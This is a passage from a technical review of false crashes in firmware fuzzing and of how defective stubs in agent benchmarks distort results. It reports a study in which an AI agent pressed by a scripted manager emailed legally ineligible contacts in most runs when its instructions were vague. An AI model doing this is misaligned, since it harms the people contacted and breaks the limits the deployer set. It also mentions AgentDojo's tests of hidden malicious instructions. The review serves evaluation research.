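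P2IM, which had run 10 of Zhou and colleagues' 16 programs, failed on all 2,468 samples that passed the check. µEmu produced peripheral models for 295, and a newer tool, AidFuzzer, could start only eight. Li and colleagues then fuzzed the samples that Fuzzware, Hoedur and MultiFuzz could run, three times each for one hour per run. These runs reached 9% to 12% of the code on average.

Even so, Fuzzware reported crashes in 521 of the 1,471 samples it could run (35%), Hoedur in 619 of 1,485 (42%) and MultiFuzz in 681 of 1,499 (45%). Li and colleagues concluded from manual analysis that most of the crashes were false, and they have not confirmed any new vulnerabilities. Their results support that conclusion but don't give an exact rate, because the team did not check every crash and short runs that reach a tenth of the code are unlikely to find many real bugs.

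They did estimate what caused the crashes, for Fuzzware and MultiFuzz:

| Apparent cause | Fuzzware | MultiFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong memory map | 148,448 (70.1%) | 38,192 (56.3%) |
| Wrong or incomplete peripheral behaviour | 12,201 (5.8%) | 18,561 (27.3%) |
| Interrupts at impossible times | 6,127 (2.9%) | 2,710 (4.0%) |
| Unsupported instructions | 12,315 (5.8%) | 1,549 (2.3%) |
| Other faults in the tool | – | 41 (0.1%) |
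| Cause not identified | 32,684 (15.4%) | 6,840 (10.1%) |
| All reports together | 211,775 | 67,893 |

Fuzzware and MultiFuzz count crashes differently, so their totals do not show that MultiFuzz is three times as accurate. Fuzzware does not remove duplicates, while MultiFuzz groups most crashes by where they happened in the code. For example, Fuzzware counted 152,680 reads from unmapped addresses in 374 samples, but MultiFuzz counted only 1,565 in 511 samples. MultiFuzz's total also includes 2,987 hangs.

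The percentages are also shares of reports, so a program that crashes thousands of times has a large influence on them. One sample produced 5,435 crashes under Fuzzware.

By these figures, wrong memory maps cause far more false crashes than peripheral errors and badly timed interrupts combined, but the figures may overstate their importance. Li and colleagues assigned most crashes to a cause by looking at the address the firmware tried to access. If the emulator had nothing at that address but a real chip might have memory there, they counted the crash as a memory-map error. They warn that this method is rough and cannot establish the cause of a particular crash.

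These address ranges cover about five-eighths of all possible 32-bit addresses, so a corrupted pointer with a random value would usually count as a memory-map error, even if a bad peripheral value had corrupted it. More than nine in ten of MultiFuzz's supposed memory-map crashes are attempts to run code at a forbidden address, which also happens when firmware follows a corrupted function pointer. Li and colleagues traced 98 crashes by hand, all from runs that had reached at least 10% of the code, and blamed peripheral behaviour or interrupt timing for every one.

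The hand-traced crashes are not typical either, because a wrong memory map often stops a program before it reaches 10% of its code. The two results are compatible if bad memory maps cause many of the early crashes and peripheral errors cause most of the later ones. This would also fit the results of Ghinami and colleagues, who knew which chips they were simulating and found that the false crashes they explained came from peripheral values and interrupts.

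A tester who has the chip's manual can correct the memory map and remove a large class of false crashes without modelling any peripheral. Li and colleagues chose to study testers without that information, and left out tools such as SEmu that need a manual or driver code. Their figures apply to fuzzing unidentified firmware, and a manufacturer testing its own product should see fewer false crashes.

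Adding a partial hardware model can increase the number of crashes. Li and colleagues compared Fuzzware with and without GDMA, the extension that infers DMA transfers. Across the 27 samples whose results changed, the total number of crashes rose from 20,371 to 21,291 with GDMA. One sample fell from 5,435 crashes to 140, while another rose from 1,328 to 5,410. Some of the added crashes may be real, because GDMA also reached slightly more code, but at least one came from the misclassified pointer described earlier.

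### A user-mode tool with few false crashes

*Greenhouse* (Tay, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for Linux-based routers that emulates neither peripherals nor an operating system. If leaving out hardware were enough to cause false crashes, this tool should produce many of them. Greenhouse takes one program from the router, usually its web server, and runs it in QEMU's user mode. It checks whether the program responds properly. If it doesn't, Greenhouse looks for what is blocking it, applies a fix and tries again, up to 25 times.

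Many fixes are simple, such as creating a missing file or supplying a configuration value. When these fail, Greenhouse alters the program itself. It can reverse a branch that leads to an early exit, force the program out of a waiting loop, or blank out an instruction that causes a crash. These changes could easily create false crashes, for instance by removing a security check.

Tay and colleagues used Greenhouse to get working web servers from 2,841 of 7,140 firmware images. They examined the fuzzing results for 14 services, eight from an earlier tool's test set and six chosen at random. After removing duplicates with software and by hand, they had 79 unique crashes and confirmed 26 new vulnerabilities. None of the crashes came from Greenhouse's changes to the programs.

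At most eight of the 79 crashes, or about 10%, were false, because the paper's appendix traces the other 71 to the 26 vulnerabilities. A single unchecked return value caused 12 of the crashes. Of the eight untraced crashes, seven were in one router's web server and were too complex to diagnose in the time available. Tay and colleagues could not reproduce the eighth. They explain that their fuzzing setup treats every request as independent, but many web servers store information between requests, such as who has logged in, so some crashes may depend on earlier requests.

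In microcontroller fuzzers such as Fuzzware, the fuzzer controls both the program's input and what the hardware reports about itself. In Greenhouse, the fuzzer controls only the network request, which an attacker could also write. The program gets its other information from ordinary files and the host computer's Linux kernel, which do not change at random. A missing device is therefore more likely to stop a Greenhouse program from starting than to make it crash during fuzzing, and Greenhouse did fail to produce a working server for 60% of the images.

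This weakens the link that Ghinami and colleagues draw between false positives and user-mode simulation, a term they use broadly. Their results show that letting a fuzzer invent hardware state can cause false crashes, but not that user-mode emulation in QEMU's sense is prone to them. The comparison with Greenhouse is loose because the firmware and the methods of checking crashes differed, and 14 services are a small sample.

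Full-system emulation does not guarantee realistic behaviour either. Tay and colleagues also ran FirmAE, which boots router firmware in a full-system emulator. From 846 ASUS firmware images, FirmAE produced 11 working web servers and Greenhouse produced 789. FirmAE could often connect to the other servers, but many returned a success code with a "file not found" page. FirmAE checked only for a reply, so it counted these broken servers as successes.

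The result was reversed for TP-Link, where FirmAE got 441 servers working and Greenhouse got 66. Many TP-Link web servers depend on other programs that start when the router boots. FirmAE starts those programs and Greenhouse generally does not.

As another check, Tay and colleagues tried 125 published attacks on every server that would at least accept a connection. They recorded 717 successful attacks on 3,526 Greenhouse servers and 844 on 4,058 FirmAE servers, about one for every five servers in both cases. By this measure, at least, user-mode emulation preserved real vulnerabilities about as well as full-system emulation.

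Tay and colleagues argue that testers often do not need accurate hardware. In a random sample of 100 recently published firmware vulnerabilities, only 14 were related to hardware. The argument is reasonable for a router's web server but does not carry over well to microcontrollers, where the drivers are part of the program under test and almost all input passes through them.

### Why impossible paths raise code coverage

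Developers of firmware fuzzers usually try to reach as much code as possible, and an inaccurate emulator can make this easier. Zhou and colleagues give an example from the firmware of an industrial controller. Its serial-port interrupt handler checks status bits to decide whether to run the branch for receiving a byte, sending a byte or handling a line error. If the fuzzer sets those bits, it can soon get credit for reaching all three branches, even though a healthy device would seldom or never run the error branch.

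The same inaccuracy delays the fuzzer elsewhere. The controller's main program does nothing with incoming data until more than seven bytes have arrived, which requires the emulator to repeatedly fire the right interrupt and return the right status bits. An emulator that rotates through interrupts regardless of their function takes a long time to do this. The fuzzer can quickly cover the error-handling code and still leave the controller's actual work untested.

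SEmu did not always have the highest coverage. In a program called Console, it reached a median of 30.2% of the code, compared with 33.1% for P2IM. In the drone firmware, it reached 57.6%, compared with 46.7% for P2IM. Zhou and colleagues attribute SEmu's lower figures mainly to error handlers. For example, I2C, a short-range link between chips, can have a separate interrupt for hardware faults. P2IM and µEmu trigger this interrupt regularly, but SEmu does not because its simulated hardware never has faults.

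Lower coverage of this kind is only partly a sign of accuracy, although they present it as one. Real hardware sometimes fails, and a bug in the code that handles the failure can be serious in a drone or a medical device. An emulator of hardware that never fails will never find such a bug. If the target environment includes faulty sensors and loose wires, some of the error paths that P2IM explores are realistic, although it may still reach them at times that would be impossible on real hardware.

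### Speed, labour and missing information

Simulating the peripherals made Ghinami and colleagues' tool about half as fast as Fuzzware. The slowdown is a modest drawback if it avoids hundreds of false reports. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of the 876 crashes in the CAN application would need 146 hours, which is a much greater burden than running a computer for another day.

Qin and colleagues cite a much larger figure from earlier work, which found QEMU's system mode to be about 26 times slower than its user mode. At that rate, a 24-hour campaign in system mode would complete only as many runs as a 55-minute campaign in user mode. The two figures measure different things. Ghinami and colleagues added peripherals to Fuzzware, which already emulates a processor running the complete firmware, while switching a Linux program from user mode to system mode adds an entire virtual machine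 with its own kernel.

Tay and colleagues report another twofold difference, this time in favour of Greenhouse over EQUAFL, an earlier fuzzing tool. Both tools fuzz in user mode, so this difference does not measure how much worse full-system emulation performs. EQUAFL uses a full-system emulator only to prepare the files and settings, which it then copies to the user-mode environment.

Testers can avoid some of the slowdown by being accurate only where the program needs it. FirmWell, the tool by Qin and colleagues, runs a router's full start-up sequence mostly in user mode. It puts the processes in a shared container so they can exchange files and messages as they would on the router, and it switches to system mode when user mode lacks a necessary feature. On average it took 12 minutes to get an image running, compared with 22 to 101 minutes for three earlier tools that reproduced the start-up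 less faithfully.

Human labour is harder to reduce. Zhou and colleagues asked three developers to repair SEmu's faulty rules for the I2C unit of one chip, which took them two hours on average. The researchers estimate that an expert would need more than a week to write the same model by hand. Ghinami and colleagues found the models they wanted in an existing library, but had to adapt the drone and robot firmware to fit them.

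All of these methods require the tester to know which chip the firmware runs on, and SEmu also needs a manual that describes the chip fully. Some manuals are incomplete, such as the one for a popular Nordic Bluetooth chip, which refers readers to the general Bluetooth specification for part of the radio's behaviour. SEmu cannot build a model from that. When the chip is unknown, as it is for most of Li and colleagues' samples, the tester usually has to accept an inaccurate emulator and sort the real crashes from the false ones afterwards.

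## How testers tell a false crash from a real one

A fuzzing campaign produces a set of inputs that crashed the emulated firmware, which the tester must sort into real bugs, false crashes and duplicates. The tester reruns each crash, groups the duplicates, traces a crash from each group back to its origin and decides whether real hardware could have produced it. If a better emulator or the device itself is available, the tester can also try to reproduce the failure there. Rerunning and grouping take mostly computer time, but someone who knows the chip has to judge what the hardware could do.

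### Rerunning and grouping the crashes

Rerunning a crashing input is quick but does not always reproduce the crash. In *FirmRCA*, Chang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) followed the official instructions to replay 61 crashing inputs that Fuzzware's developers had published. Only 41 crashed again, at an average of 0.82 seconds per replay. A crash that recurs may still be false, as with Zhou and colleagues' replays.

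Rerunning a crash in a second emulator gives better evidence if the two emulators have different faults. Duong and colleagues note that some false crashes appear only under certain fuzzers, so a crash that disappears under another tool is suspect. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence, because tools that share a design can produce the same false crash. Hoedur, for instance, takes its peripheral models from Fuzzware and uses the same generic memory map.

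Grouping should let the analyst study each bug once, but the usual rules can split one bug into many or merge several into one. Duong and colleagues give examples of both:

- **Splitting:** A tool that compares call stacks (the lists of functions in progress) can count one bug twice if interrupt timing differs between runs, much as AFL does when it compares edges.
- **Merging:** A program called Gateway has two buffers close together in memory. An overflow in either can corrupt the same function pointer, so both bugs crash the program at the same place. Fuzzware's rule, which compares the crashing instruction and the return address, treats them as one.

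The address used to group crashes also affects the crash count. When firmware follows a corrupted function pointer, it may jump to a different address each time. Hoedur groups these crashes by the destination address, while MultiFuzz uses the address of the last instruction before the jump. Li and colleagues explain that Hoedur can therefore report many crashes for a fault that MultiFuzz reports once.

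Splitting crashes with one cause into several groups wastes time, but merging crashes with different causes can hide a real bug, because an analyst who examines one crash and finds it false may dismiss the whole group. Large numbers of crashes can also hide a bug. In the firmware of a radio-controlled door lock, one easily triggered bug produced about 1,600 crashes. Fuzzware's developers reported two bugs there, and Duong and colleagues later found a third, which evaluations of five other fuzzers on the same firmware had also missed.

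### Tracing a bad value backwards

Firmware may keep running long after something has corrupted its memory. In one of the crashes that Chang and colleagues studied, 215,102 instructions ran between the fault and the crash. Their tool, FirmRCA, automates the search back to the fault:

1. It replays the crash and logs every instruction, along with the address and value of every successful memory read and write. Logging raises the average replay time to 5.47 seconds and produces about 23 MB of data.
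2. It starts from the register or memory location that supplied the bad address. It finds the instruction that last wrote that value, then the instructions that supplied that instruction's inputs, and so on.
3. It ranks the instructions it has found. Repeated steps in a loop, such as copying one byte after another, move down the list. Earlier writes to the memory location involved in the crash move up.

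Testers need the memory log because two instructions can refer to the same location in different ways. In one Zephyr bug, a function stores a zero at the address in register R3 plus 16. A later function reads from R0 plus 16 and uses the result as a pointer. Both addresses are 0x201073d4, which is clear from the log but not from the instructions alone.

FirmRCA ranked the root cause among its top ten instructions in 38 of the 41 crashes, and ranked it first in 29. Two older methods, which Chang and colleagues adapted to ARM processors, succeeded in 3 and 8. Nine of the crashes were fairly easy because the faulty instruction came only two instructions before the crash. But FirmRCA also succeeded in 10 of the 11 cases where more than half the recorded run separated the fault from the crash.

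### When the origin is a wrong branch

Li and colleagues tested FirmRCA on 100 randomly chosen crashes from their own fuzzing of commercial firmware. They used only runs that had reached at least 10% of the code, because crashes after start-up seemed more likely to be real. FirmRCA returned a list of suspect instructions for 98 of the 100 crashes.

FirmRCA does not decide whether a crash is real. The 98 crashes mentioned earlier, which were traced by hand through both the data and the branches, were all false. In 79 of them, FirmRCA had listed an instruction related to the immediate cause, but the emulation error that led to that cause came earlier. In the other 19, the listed instructions were unrelated to the cause.

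If the 98 crashes were independent samples, the fact that all of them were false would suggest that at most about 3% of such crashes are real. But one program can produce thousands of related crashes, so the effective sample may be much smaller.

FirmRCA's poorer performance here is partly due to the type of crash. The 61 inputs in the Fuzzware set apparently correspond to the 61 crashes that Fuzzware's developers had classified earlier, and they counted only three as false. A list of firmware instructions can include the cause of a real crash, because the faulty instruction is in the firmware. A false crash comes from an error in the emulator, so the list can show at most where the wrong value or interrupt entered the firmware.

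Sometimes tracing data does not lead even that far, as in sample #3349, the null-pointer crash described earlier. The start-up code correctly sets the pointer to zero. After a wrong peripheral response, the firmware skips the function that should replace the zero, and later code tries to access address 0xC.

FirmRCA looks for the last instruction that wrote to the pointer and finds the start-up code that set it to zero. That code is correct, because the zero was meant to be temporary. The crash happened because the write that should have replaced the zero never took place, so a log of completed writes doesn't contain the cause. The pointer also can't be traced back to the peripheral through the data, because the peripheral's value was never copied into the pointer or used to calculate it.

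To find the cause, an analyst has to look at code that did not run, work out which function should have set the pointer, and find the branch that skipped it. This is hard to automate because almost every instruction depends on some earlier branch, so a tool that followed all these dependencies would flag much of the program.

Testers can also compare many crashing runs with similar runs that do not crash. Chang and colleagues consider this too slow for large-scale firmware fuzzing. The comparison would also fail if the emulator gave the same wrong response every time, because there would be no crash-free runs to compare.

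Li and colleagues propose recording inputs, branches, peripheral events, interrupts and the emulator's state together in a replayable form. This would make the missing connection easier to find but would produce more data, and they found that FirmRCA's time and memory use already grew almost exponentially on long runs. Chang and colleagues had reported only modest growth in time and analysed a run of nearly two million instructions. The two teams used different firmware, which may explain the disagreement.

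### Deciding what the hardware could have done

Once the analyst knows where a crash began, they consult the chip's manual or driver code. If the crash began with a register value, they check whether the register can hold that value in the device's current state. If it began with an interrupt, they check whether the interrupt met the three conditions that real hardware requires.

The three crashes that Fuzzware's developers classed as false depend on details of hardware behavior. A Zephyr radio driver accepted packet lengths up to 255, but the developers judged that the real radio would not report more than 127. Another Zephyr crash occurred only if an interrupt arrived before the firmware had set a pointer. In a USB driver, a four-bit register field could hold channel numbers up to 15, but the hardware used fewer channels.

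Experts can disagree about whether a crash is false. The appendix table in Duong and colleagues' benchmark includes many crashes from the Fuzzware set, apparently with the same numbering. Fuzzware's developers counted no false crashes among 16 from the programs first used to test P2IM, but Duong and colleagues labeled three of these as false. For the programs first used to test µEmu, Fuzzware's developers counted one false crash and Duong and colleagues counted five.

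Fuzzware puts 16 crashes in a separate category, probably because the firmware had not properly handled initialisation, for example by failing to check whether a start-up step had succeeded. Such a crash can happen on the real device only if the peripheral sometimes fails to start, so whether it counts as false depends on which hardware faults the target environment includes.

Finding a root cause takes Duong and colleagues between 30 minutes and four hours per bug. At that rate, analysing Li and colleagues' 98 crashes one by one would take 49 to 392 hours, although it would take less time if some crashes shared a cause.

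### Replaying the crash on better hardware

A tester who is still unsure can try to reproduce the crash on the device or in an emulator with full peripheral models. The tester can't simply copy the crashing input across, because an input from Fuzzware is mostly a list of values for the emulator to return when the firmware reads peripheral registers. A real serial port, or a simulated one like that of Ghinami and colleagues, sets its own status bits, so the tester controls only the incoming bytes.

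The analyst has to find an outside input that would produce the register values behind the crash. For a serial-port crash, this may mean extracting the data bytes and sending them as a message. If the crash also depends on the status register indicating a byte that never arrived, no message will reproduce it, which is good evidence that the crash is false.

A failed replay is weaker evidence that a crash is false when timing matters. A real race condition may occur only if an interrupt arrives within a few instructions of a particular point, and a tester may miss that moment many times. The device may also keep running after the bug has corrupted its memory, so a run without a crash doesn't rule out the bug.

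Some ARM chips have a tracing unit that records which instructions run, and this can help detect such cases. But the tester has to enable it in the hardware, and Chang and colleagues see no advantage in the quantity or quality of its data over their emulator log.

Researchers in this area do not yet routinely replay crashes on real hardware. Some verdicts, such as those of Li and colleagues and Ghinami and colleagues, rest on analysis by hand. Such verdicts are probably right for crashes caused by values that the chip's manual rules out, but they are less certain for crashes that depend on timing.

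### Bug oracles

Once an analyst has explained a bug, a program can detect it in other crashes. Duong and colleagues do this with bug oracles, short pieces of code that check the state of the emulated processor during a replay. Each oracle specifies one or more instructions at which to pause, the registers or memory to read there, and the condition that indicates the bug has occurred.

In one Zephyr program, for example, the firmware does not check a device's type, so a user can run a CAN controller command on another type of device. The oracle pauses at address 0x08005e28, just before the firmware uses the device's function table, and reports the bug if the pointer to that table is not 0x0800f7e4, the address of the CAN table.

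Replaying a fuzzer's saved inputs with these checks shows whether each run reached the faulty code, met the bug's condition and then crashed. If a run triggers several bugs, the software counts only the first, because the damage from that bug may have caused the others. The checks can also run during fuzzing and stop a run as soon as it triggers a known bug, so that the fuzzer can't use the corrupted memory to explore further.

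Writing an oracle takes about 30 minutes on top of the root-cause analysis. The analyst then checks that it matches every crash caused by the bug it was written for and none caused by other known bugs. Crashes that no oracle matches still need manual analysis, but the analyst no longer has to pick them out from hundreds of crashes caused by a known bug.

An oracle can identify a false crash as well as a real one. It could detect the USB overflow described earlier by checking whether the reported byte count is larger than the buffer. A person still has to judge whether the real controller could report such a count, and the benchmark records a false crash by adding "FP" to the bug's name. About 45 entries in its appendix table have this label, across 16 of the 33 programs. The benchmark's total of 187 distinct bugs seems to include the false ones, which would make about a quarter of them false.

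### Automated triage in recent work

Testers still search for false crashes mostly by hand. Li and colleagues surveyed research from 2010 to 2025 and found only one tool, FirmRCA, for analysing crashes after fuzzing microcontroller firmware. Chang and colleagues suggested that a language model could turn FirmRCA's ranked instructions into a readable explanation, but left this for future work.

Language models have so far been used more to build emulators than to tell false crashes from real ones. *FirmCure* (2026), a paper on Linux-based firmware, says existing work with language models focuses on specific stages of rehosting, such as peripheral modelling. Better emulation prevents some false crashes but does not identify the ones that remain.

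The same models could probably help with triage. Lei and colleagues have already used one to extract peripheral behaviour from driver code, and similar information would help testers determine whether a register can hold a certain value. Testers would still need to give the model the name of the chip the firmware runs on, and a record of the branches as well as the data.

### Whether false crashes are worth keeping

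Duong and colleagues argue that false crashes are worth keeping because they expose assumptions that may fail on other hardware. This argument comes from Fuzzware's developers.

The Zephyr radio driver doesn't check the packet length, so a radio that reported 200 bytes would cause a real overflow. However, a driver is usually written for a particular peripheral, so a manufacturer that changes the radio may also replace the driver, which would remove the unsafe assumption. The risk is greater when several chips share a driver, or when the assumption is in code above the driver that stays the same on every chip.

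Many false crashes reveal no such assumption. Li and colleagues roughly attribute about three-quarters of Fuzzware's crash reports to unsupported instructions and wrong memory maps, which are faults of the emulator alone. Some peripheral errors are also uninformative because they create combinations of register values that no sensible hardware design would produce.

Both teams say that false crashes could be dangerous on other hardware, but neither reports testing this directly by moving the firmware to a chip without the relevant limit and trying to reproduce the crash there. Until someone does, that possibility justifies keeping a false crash when the analyst can name the missing check and a plausible chip on which it would matter.

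Duong and colleagues also say that false crashes show that a fuzzer can reach deep into a program. This is less convincing, since the fuzzer may have got there only through a state the device cannot enter. Their charts separate true from false bugs, so readers comparing fuzzers can exclude the false ones.

The decision is often simpler for a developer who has the source code. Adding a length check to the radio driver would take a few lines, which is probably less work than finding out whether any future radio could send a longer packet.

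## How stubbed tools and simplified sandboxes make a capable agent fail

An agent's tools play the same role as a microcontroller's peripherals, because the agent can observe and change its surroundings only through its tools. Testers often replace the real tools with stubs, and a stubbed booking system can go wrong in much the same ways as an emulated serial port.

| In a firmware emulator | In an agent's test environment | Likely effect on the agent |
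|---|---|---|
| A register returns a value the chip never produces | A tool returns an answer the real service could not give | It acts on false information |
| The emulator signals that a DMA transfer is complete but leaves the buffer empty | A tool returns a success message for a change it did not make | Later steps fail, or the agent never finds out |
| An interrupt fires although the firmware has disabled it | A tool carries out a request that the real service would refuse | It appears to succeed |
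| A status flag never changes | The status of a background job never changes | It waits until it runs out of steps |
| Memory, an instruction or a system file is missing | A package, permission or network route is missing | A correct approach fails |
| Registers contradict each other | Records or dates contradict each other | The result depends on which record it reads |
| A time limit cuts off a normal delay | A time or memory limit stops a normal process | The run ends before the work is done |

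The causes match better than the effects do, because an agent may notice a bad answer, work around it or believe it.

### Answers the real service could not give

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested whether an agent at a small company would stay within the law when a manager pushed for better numbers. The company was a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm with 415 invented contact records. The agent had to email quarterly results to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. The manager then complained, in scripted messages, that too few people had received the email.

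During pilot runs, Voroshilov found four faults in the sandbox. None of them produced an error message.

1. The contact search returned an empty list when it did not recognise the syntax of a query. The agent concluded that nobody matched.
2. The search ignored misspelled field names. A query meant to select a few people returned all 415 records, and the agent believed it had filtered them.
3. Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures, so the agent could not detect its own mistakes.
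4. The database kept the records in the order in which a script had generated them. A widened search returned only the fifty most clearly eligible people, so the agent could not reach the others whatever it tried to do.

Most of these answers would have been normal replies to a different request. A real database returns an empty list when nobody matches a query, but it normally returns an error when the query is malformed. Similarly, in firmware sample #2691, each register value was plausible by itself but the combination was impossible.

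The faults also biased the results in different directions. The first could make a capable agent look incapable. The second risked an artefactual failure, because a careful agent could look reckless by emailing hundreds of people it thought it had excluded. The fourth risked an artefactual success, because an agent could drop the consent filter without visible harm if the search still returned only people who had consented.

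Voroshilov invalidated six pilot runs after finding the first three faults and discarded 45 more after finding the fourth. Voroshilov found the fourth only by deliberately searching for ways the sandbox might be shielding the agent; no failing test had revealed it.

The fourth fault would have hidden the study's main result. In the repaired sandbox, the agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when its instructions were vague, but in only 4 of 15 when they stated who was eligible. (The abstract gives the second figure as 2 of 15, but in the full results that figure is for a shorter series of messages.) A script now performs fifteen checks before any run. They test the sandbox by running it rather than by inspecting its code, and one confirms that the records are shuffled.

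### Writes that never happen

MedAgentBench is a benchmark in which agents work with a simulated electronic health record. Some tasks require the agent to add an entry to a patient's record by sending a POST request, the usual web request for submitting data. The environment checks that it can parse the request and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but it doesn't write anything to the record.

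MedAgentBench describes this simplification as a deliberate choice, but the agent sees no mention of it. An agent that reads the record back to check its work will find the entry missing. It might then resend the request or tell the user that the write failed, and either would be sensible in a real hospital. The scorer treats the success message as evidence that the write took place. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71% across 12 models, therefore measure how often a model sent the right request, not how often it changed a record.

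This case comes from Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, who audited tools that are supposed to change stored data. They examined 34 such tools in four benchmarks:

- MedAgentBench;
- tau2-bench, a successor to τ-Bench that adds a telecoms company;
- AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in their data;
- MM-ToolSandbox, which tests tool use with images as well as text.

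For every benchmark except MedAgentBench, where they compared the code with its description by hand, they used a checker. It works from a contract, a file that restates the tool's description as conditions a program can test. One tau2-bench tool, `refuel_data`, adds mobile data to a customer's phone line, and its description includes the rule "Line status must be Active". The check then goes as follows:

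1. A person, or a language model under instruction, turns the rule into a condition and records the line of text it came from.
2. The checker starts a fresh environment and saves a copy of all its data.
3. It looks through the data for a case that breaks the rule, and finds a customer whose line is suspended.
4. It calls the tool to add 40 GB to that line.
5. It saves the data again and compares the two copies with each other and with the tool's reply.

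The tool should have rejected the request, but it added the 40 GB, created a bill for $80 and returned a success message. A developer had commented out the code that enforces the rule.

A second part of the checker scans the code without running it, looking for suspicious patterns such as a function that always returns a success message. It flags these for a person to investigate.

Bellibatlu and colleagues sort defects into six classes. They found the first four in published benchmarks and tested for the other two only with faults they had planted.

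| Class | What the checker looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | A success message without the promised change | MedAgentBench's writes |
| Partial effect | One promised change happens and another does not | Cancelling a flight in tau2-bench does not release the seats |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool proceeds although a stated condition is false | `refuel_data` on a suspended line |
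| Ignored argument | Changing an input makes no difference to the stored data | AgentDojo's car rental tool does not store the end time |
| Invariant break | A rule that should always hold fails after permitted calls | Planted faults only |
| Reset leak | Data from one run survive a reset | Planted faults only |

The main audit confirmed seven defective tools, plus the MedAgentBench scorer's reliance on the success message. One of the seven shows how such a defect could make a capable agent lose a point. AgentDojo's banking tool for changing a scheduled payment updates the `recurring` setting only if the new value is "true". An agent that tries to stop a payment from repeating gets a message that the payment has changed, but the payment keeps repeating. A scorer that checks the account would count this as the agent's failure.

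The flight cancellation could mislead an agent a few steps later. If the agent cancels one booking to make room for another passenger, the seats will still be unavailable.

#### When a simplification is a defect

Every simulated tool simplifies something, so the audit needed a rule for which simplifications to count as defects. Bellibatlu and colleagues count a simplification as a defect unless the text the agent sees discloses it. A comment in the source code doesn't count as disclosure, because the agent never reads it. The developer can fix a defect by correcting either the code or the description.

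This rule is fair to the agent, but it does not measure fidelity. Suppose the agent in MedAgentBench were told that its writes were only simulated. The defect would disappear under the rule, but the agent would have no reason to check its writes, so the test would be a weaker guide to how it behaves in a hospital. A stub can also match its own description exactly and still differ from the real service. Zhou and colleagues had a better reference for their firmware emulator because they took its rules from the manufacturer's manual for the real chip.

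The rule can also be too strict. In Voroshilov's sandbox, the email tool writes each message to a log, returns success and sends nothing, and the system prompt omits this. Under a literal reading of the rule, this is a phantom effect. But nothing in the task depends on a reply, so the agent could hardly have behaved differently if the emails had been sent.

#### How much the checker finds

The checker caught only 11 of the 51 faults that Bellibatlu and colleagues planted in real tools, so a tool that passes may still be defective. In 29 of the 33 cases that they scored as misses, the contract covered the fault but none of the test calls exposed it.

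Its positive results are more reliable. All 25 of its flags on planted faults were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects.

People had already found seven of the eight confirmed defects by reading code, and the code scan found the other, so running the tools mainly confirmed what the readers suspected. As a fairer test, the team chose twelve more AgentDojo tools before auditing any of them, and the checker found one new defect. Of the 25 AgentDojo tools that change data, at least 5 do not do what their descriptions say.

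A defective tool affects a score only if the agent uses it in a way that exposes the defect. The team replayed ten of tau2-bench's reference solutions, and none triggered either of the two defects they had confirmed. They then altered the reference solutions of 1,120 telecoms tasks so that the line was suspended just before the refuel and active again afterwards. The scorer gave all 1,120 full marks with the original tool and failed them all once the team restored the missing check. The scorer would therefore reward a success that depends on the defect, but nobody has measured how often real agents take this route.

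### Jobs that never finish

Suppose an agent starts a data export and has to check its status until it finishes. If the stub always returns "running", the agent can never complete the task. The balancing robot firmware that Ghinami and colleagues ran under P2IM got stuck in the same way, waiting for a transmit flag that nothing in the emulator would set.

Stubs that return fixed answers are especially likely to make a capable agent fail, because the answer to a status query has to change over time. Their advantage is speed. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AgentCE-Bench* that interaction with the environment takes up about 34% of evaluation time in WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites, and 41% in tau2-bench. Their benchmark answers tool calls from static files, which works well because the agent is filling gaps in a timetable and the facts it looks up, such as the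 price of a course, do not change.

The closest measurements of how agents respond to a failing tool come from Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which made one tool call fail partway through each task. Afterwards, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the fault. They usually changed the inputs, and fewer than 2% of runs contained three identical calls in a row. Between 25% and 32% of runs with a fault reached the limit of 15 calls, compared with 23% of normal runs.

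In those experiments the fault occurred once and later calls worked, so a job that never finished would presumably use up many more runs. Such a job could also mislead a tester who searches transcripts for pointless repetition, since repeating the same call is the correct way to wait.

A job may also be slow but otherwise normal. In firmware sample #7658, for example, two fuzzers recorded a start-up pause as a hang. Terminal-Bench, which gives agents command-line tasks, set a uniform limit of eight hours per task in version 4.0. Its maintainers report that leading models now time out rarely or never.

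### Missing packages, permissions and network routes

Coding benchmarks usually judge an agent's repair by running the project's tests, but the test environment can make a correct repair fail. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which describes a lightweight sandbox for training coding agents, gives two examples. A test for the Python library `requests` failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. The same error did not occur on the developers' Docker server. A test for the library `xarray` failed, probably because the sandbox contained a different version of another package. The developers excluded the first case and left the second unresolved.

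Memory limits are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running an earlier version of Terminal-Bench in containers that the system shut down as soon as they exceeded their memory limit. In one task, some models began by installing a standard set of data science packages, and the container ran out of memory before they wrote any code. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit.

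Counting every such shutdown as an artefactual failure would usually be wrong, because most of the agents whose containers crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. When Anthropic tripled the allowance, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate did not change by more than chance.

Success rates did rise with still larger allowances, because the agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. The machine the agent will run on determines whether the strict or the generous setting gives the more accurate result.

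A sandbox's permission rules can also determine whether an agent succeeds. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made a file unreadable in 24 tasks. Their sandbox normally stops an agent from changing a file's permissions, and DeepSeek-V4 got 9.7% of these tasks right under that restriction. When they lifted it, the model made the file readable again and its score rose to 81.9%. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 0% to 4.2%.

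The restriction therefore hid an ability that one model had and the other mostly lacked. Most of DeepSeek's failures were artefacts of the test if the deployed agent could change permissions, but realistic if a system administrator would have blocked the change.

### Records and dates that contradict each other

AgentDojo's calendar has a tool for cancelling events. According to its description, a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar. But the code only changes the event's status to "canceled", and the two tools that list events ignore the status. An agent that cancels a meeting and then checks the calendar will still see it there. Bellibatlu and colleagues' checker found this defect in code nobody had suspected.

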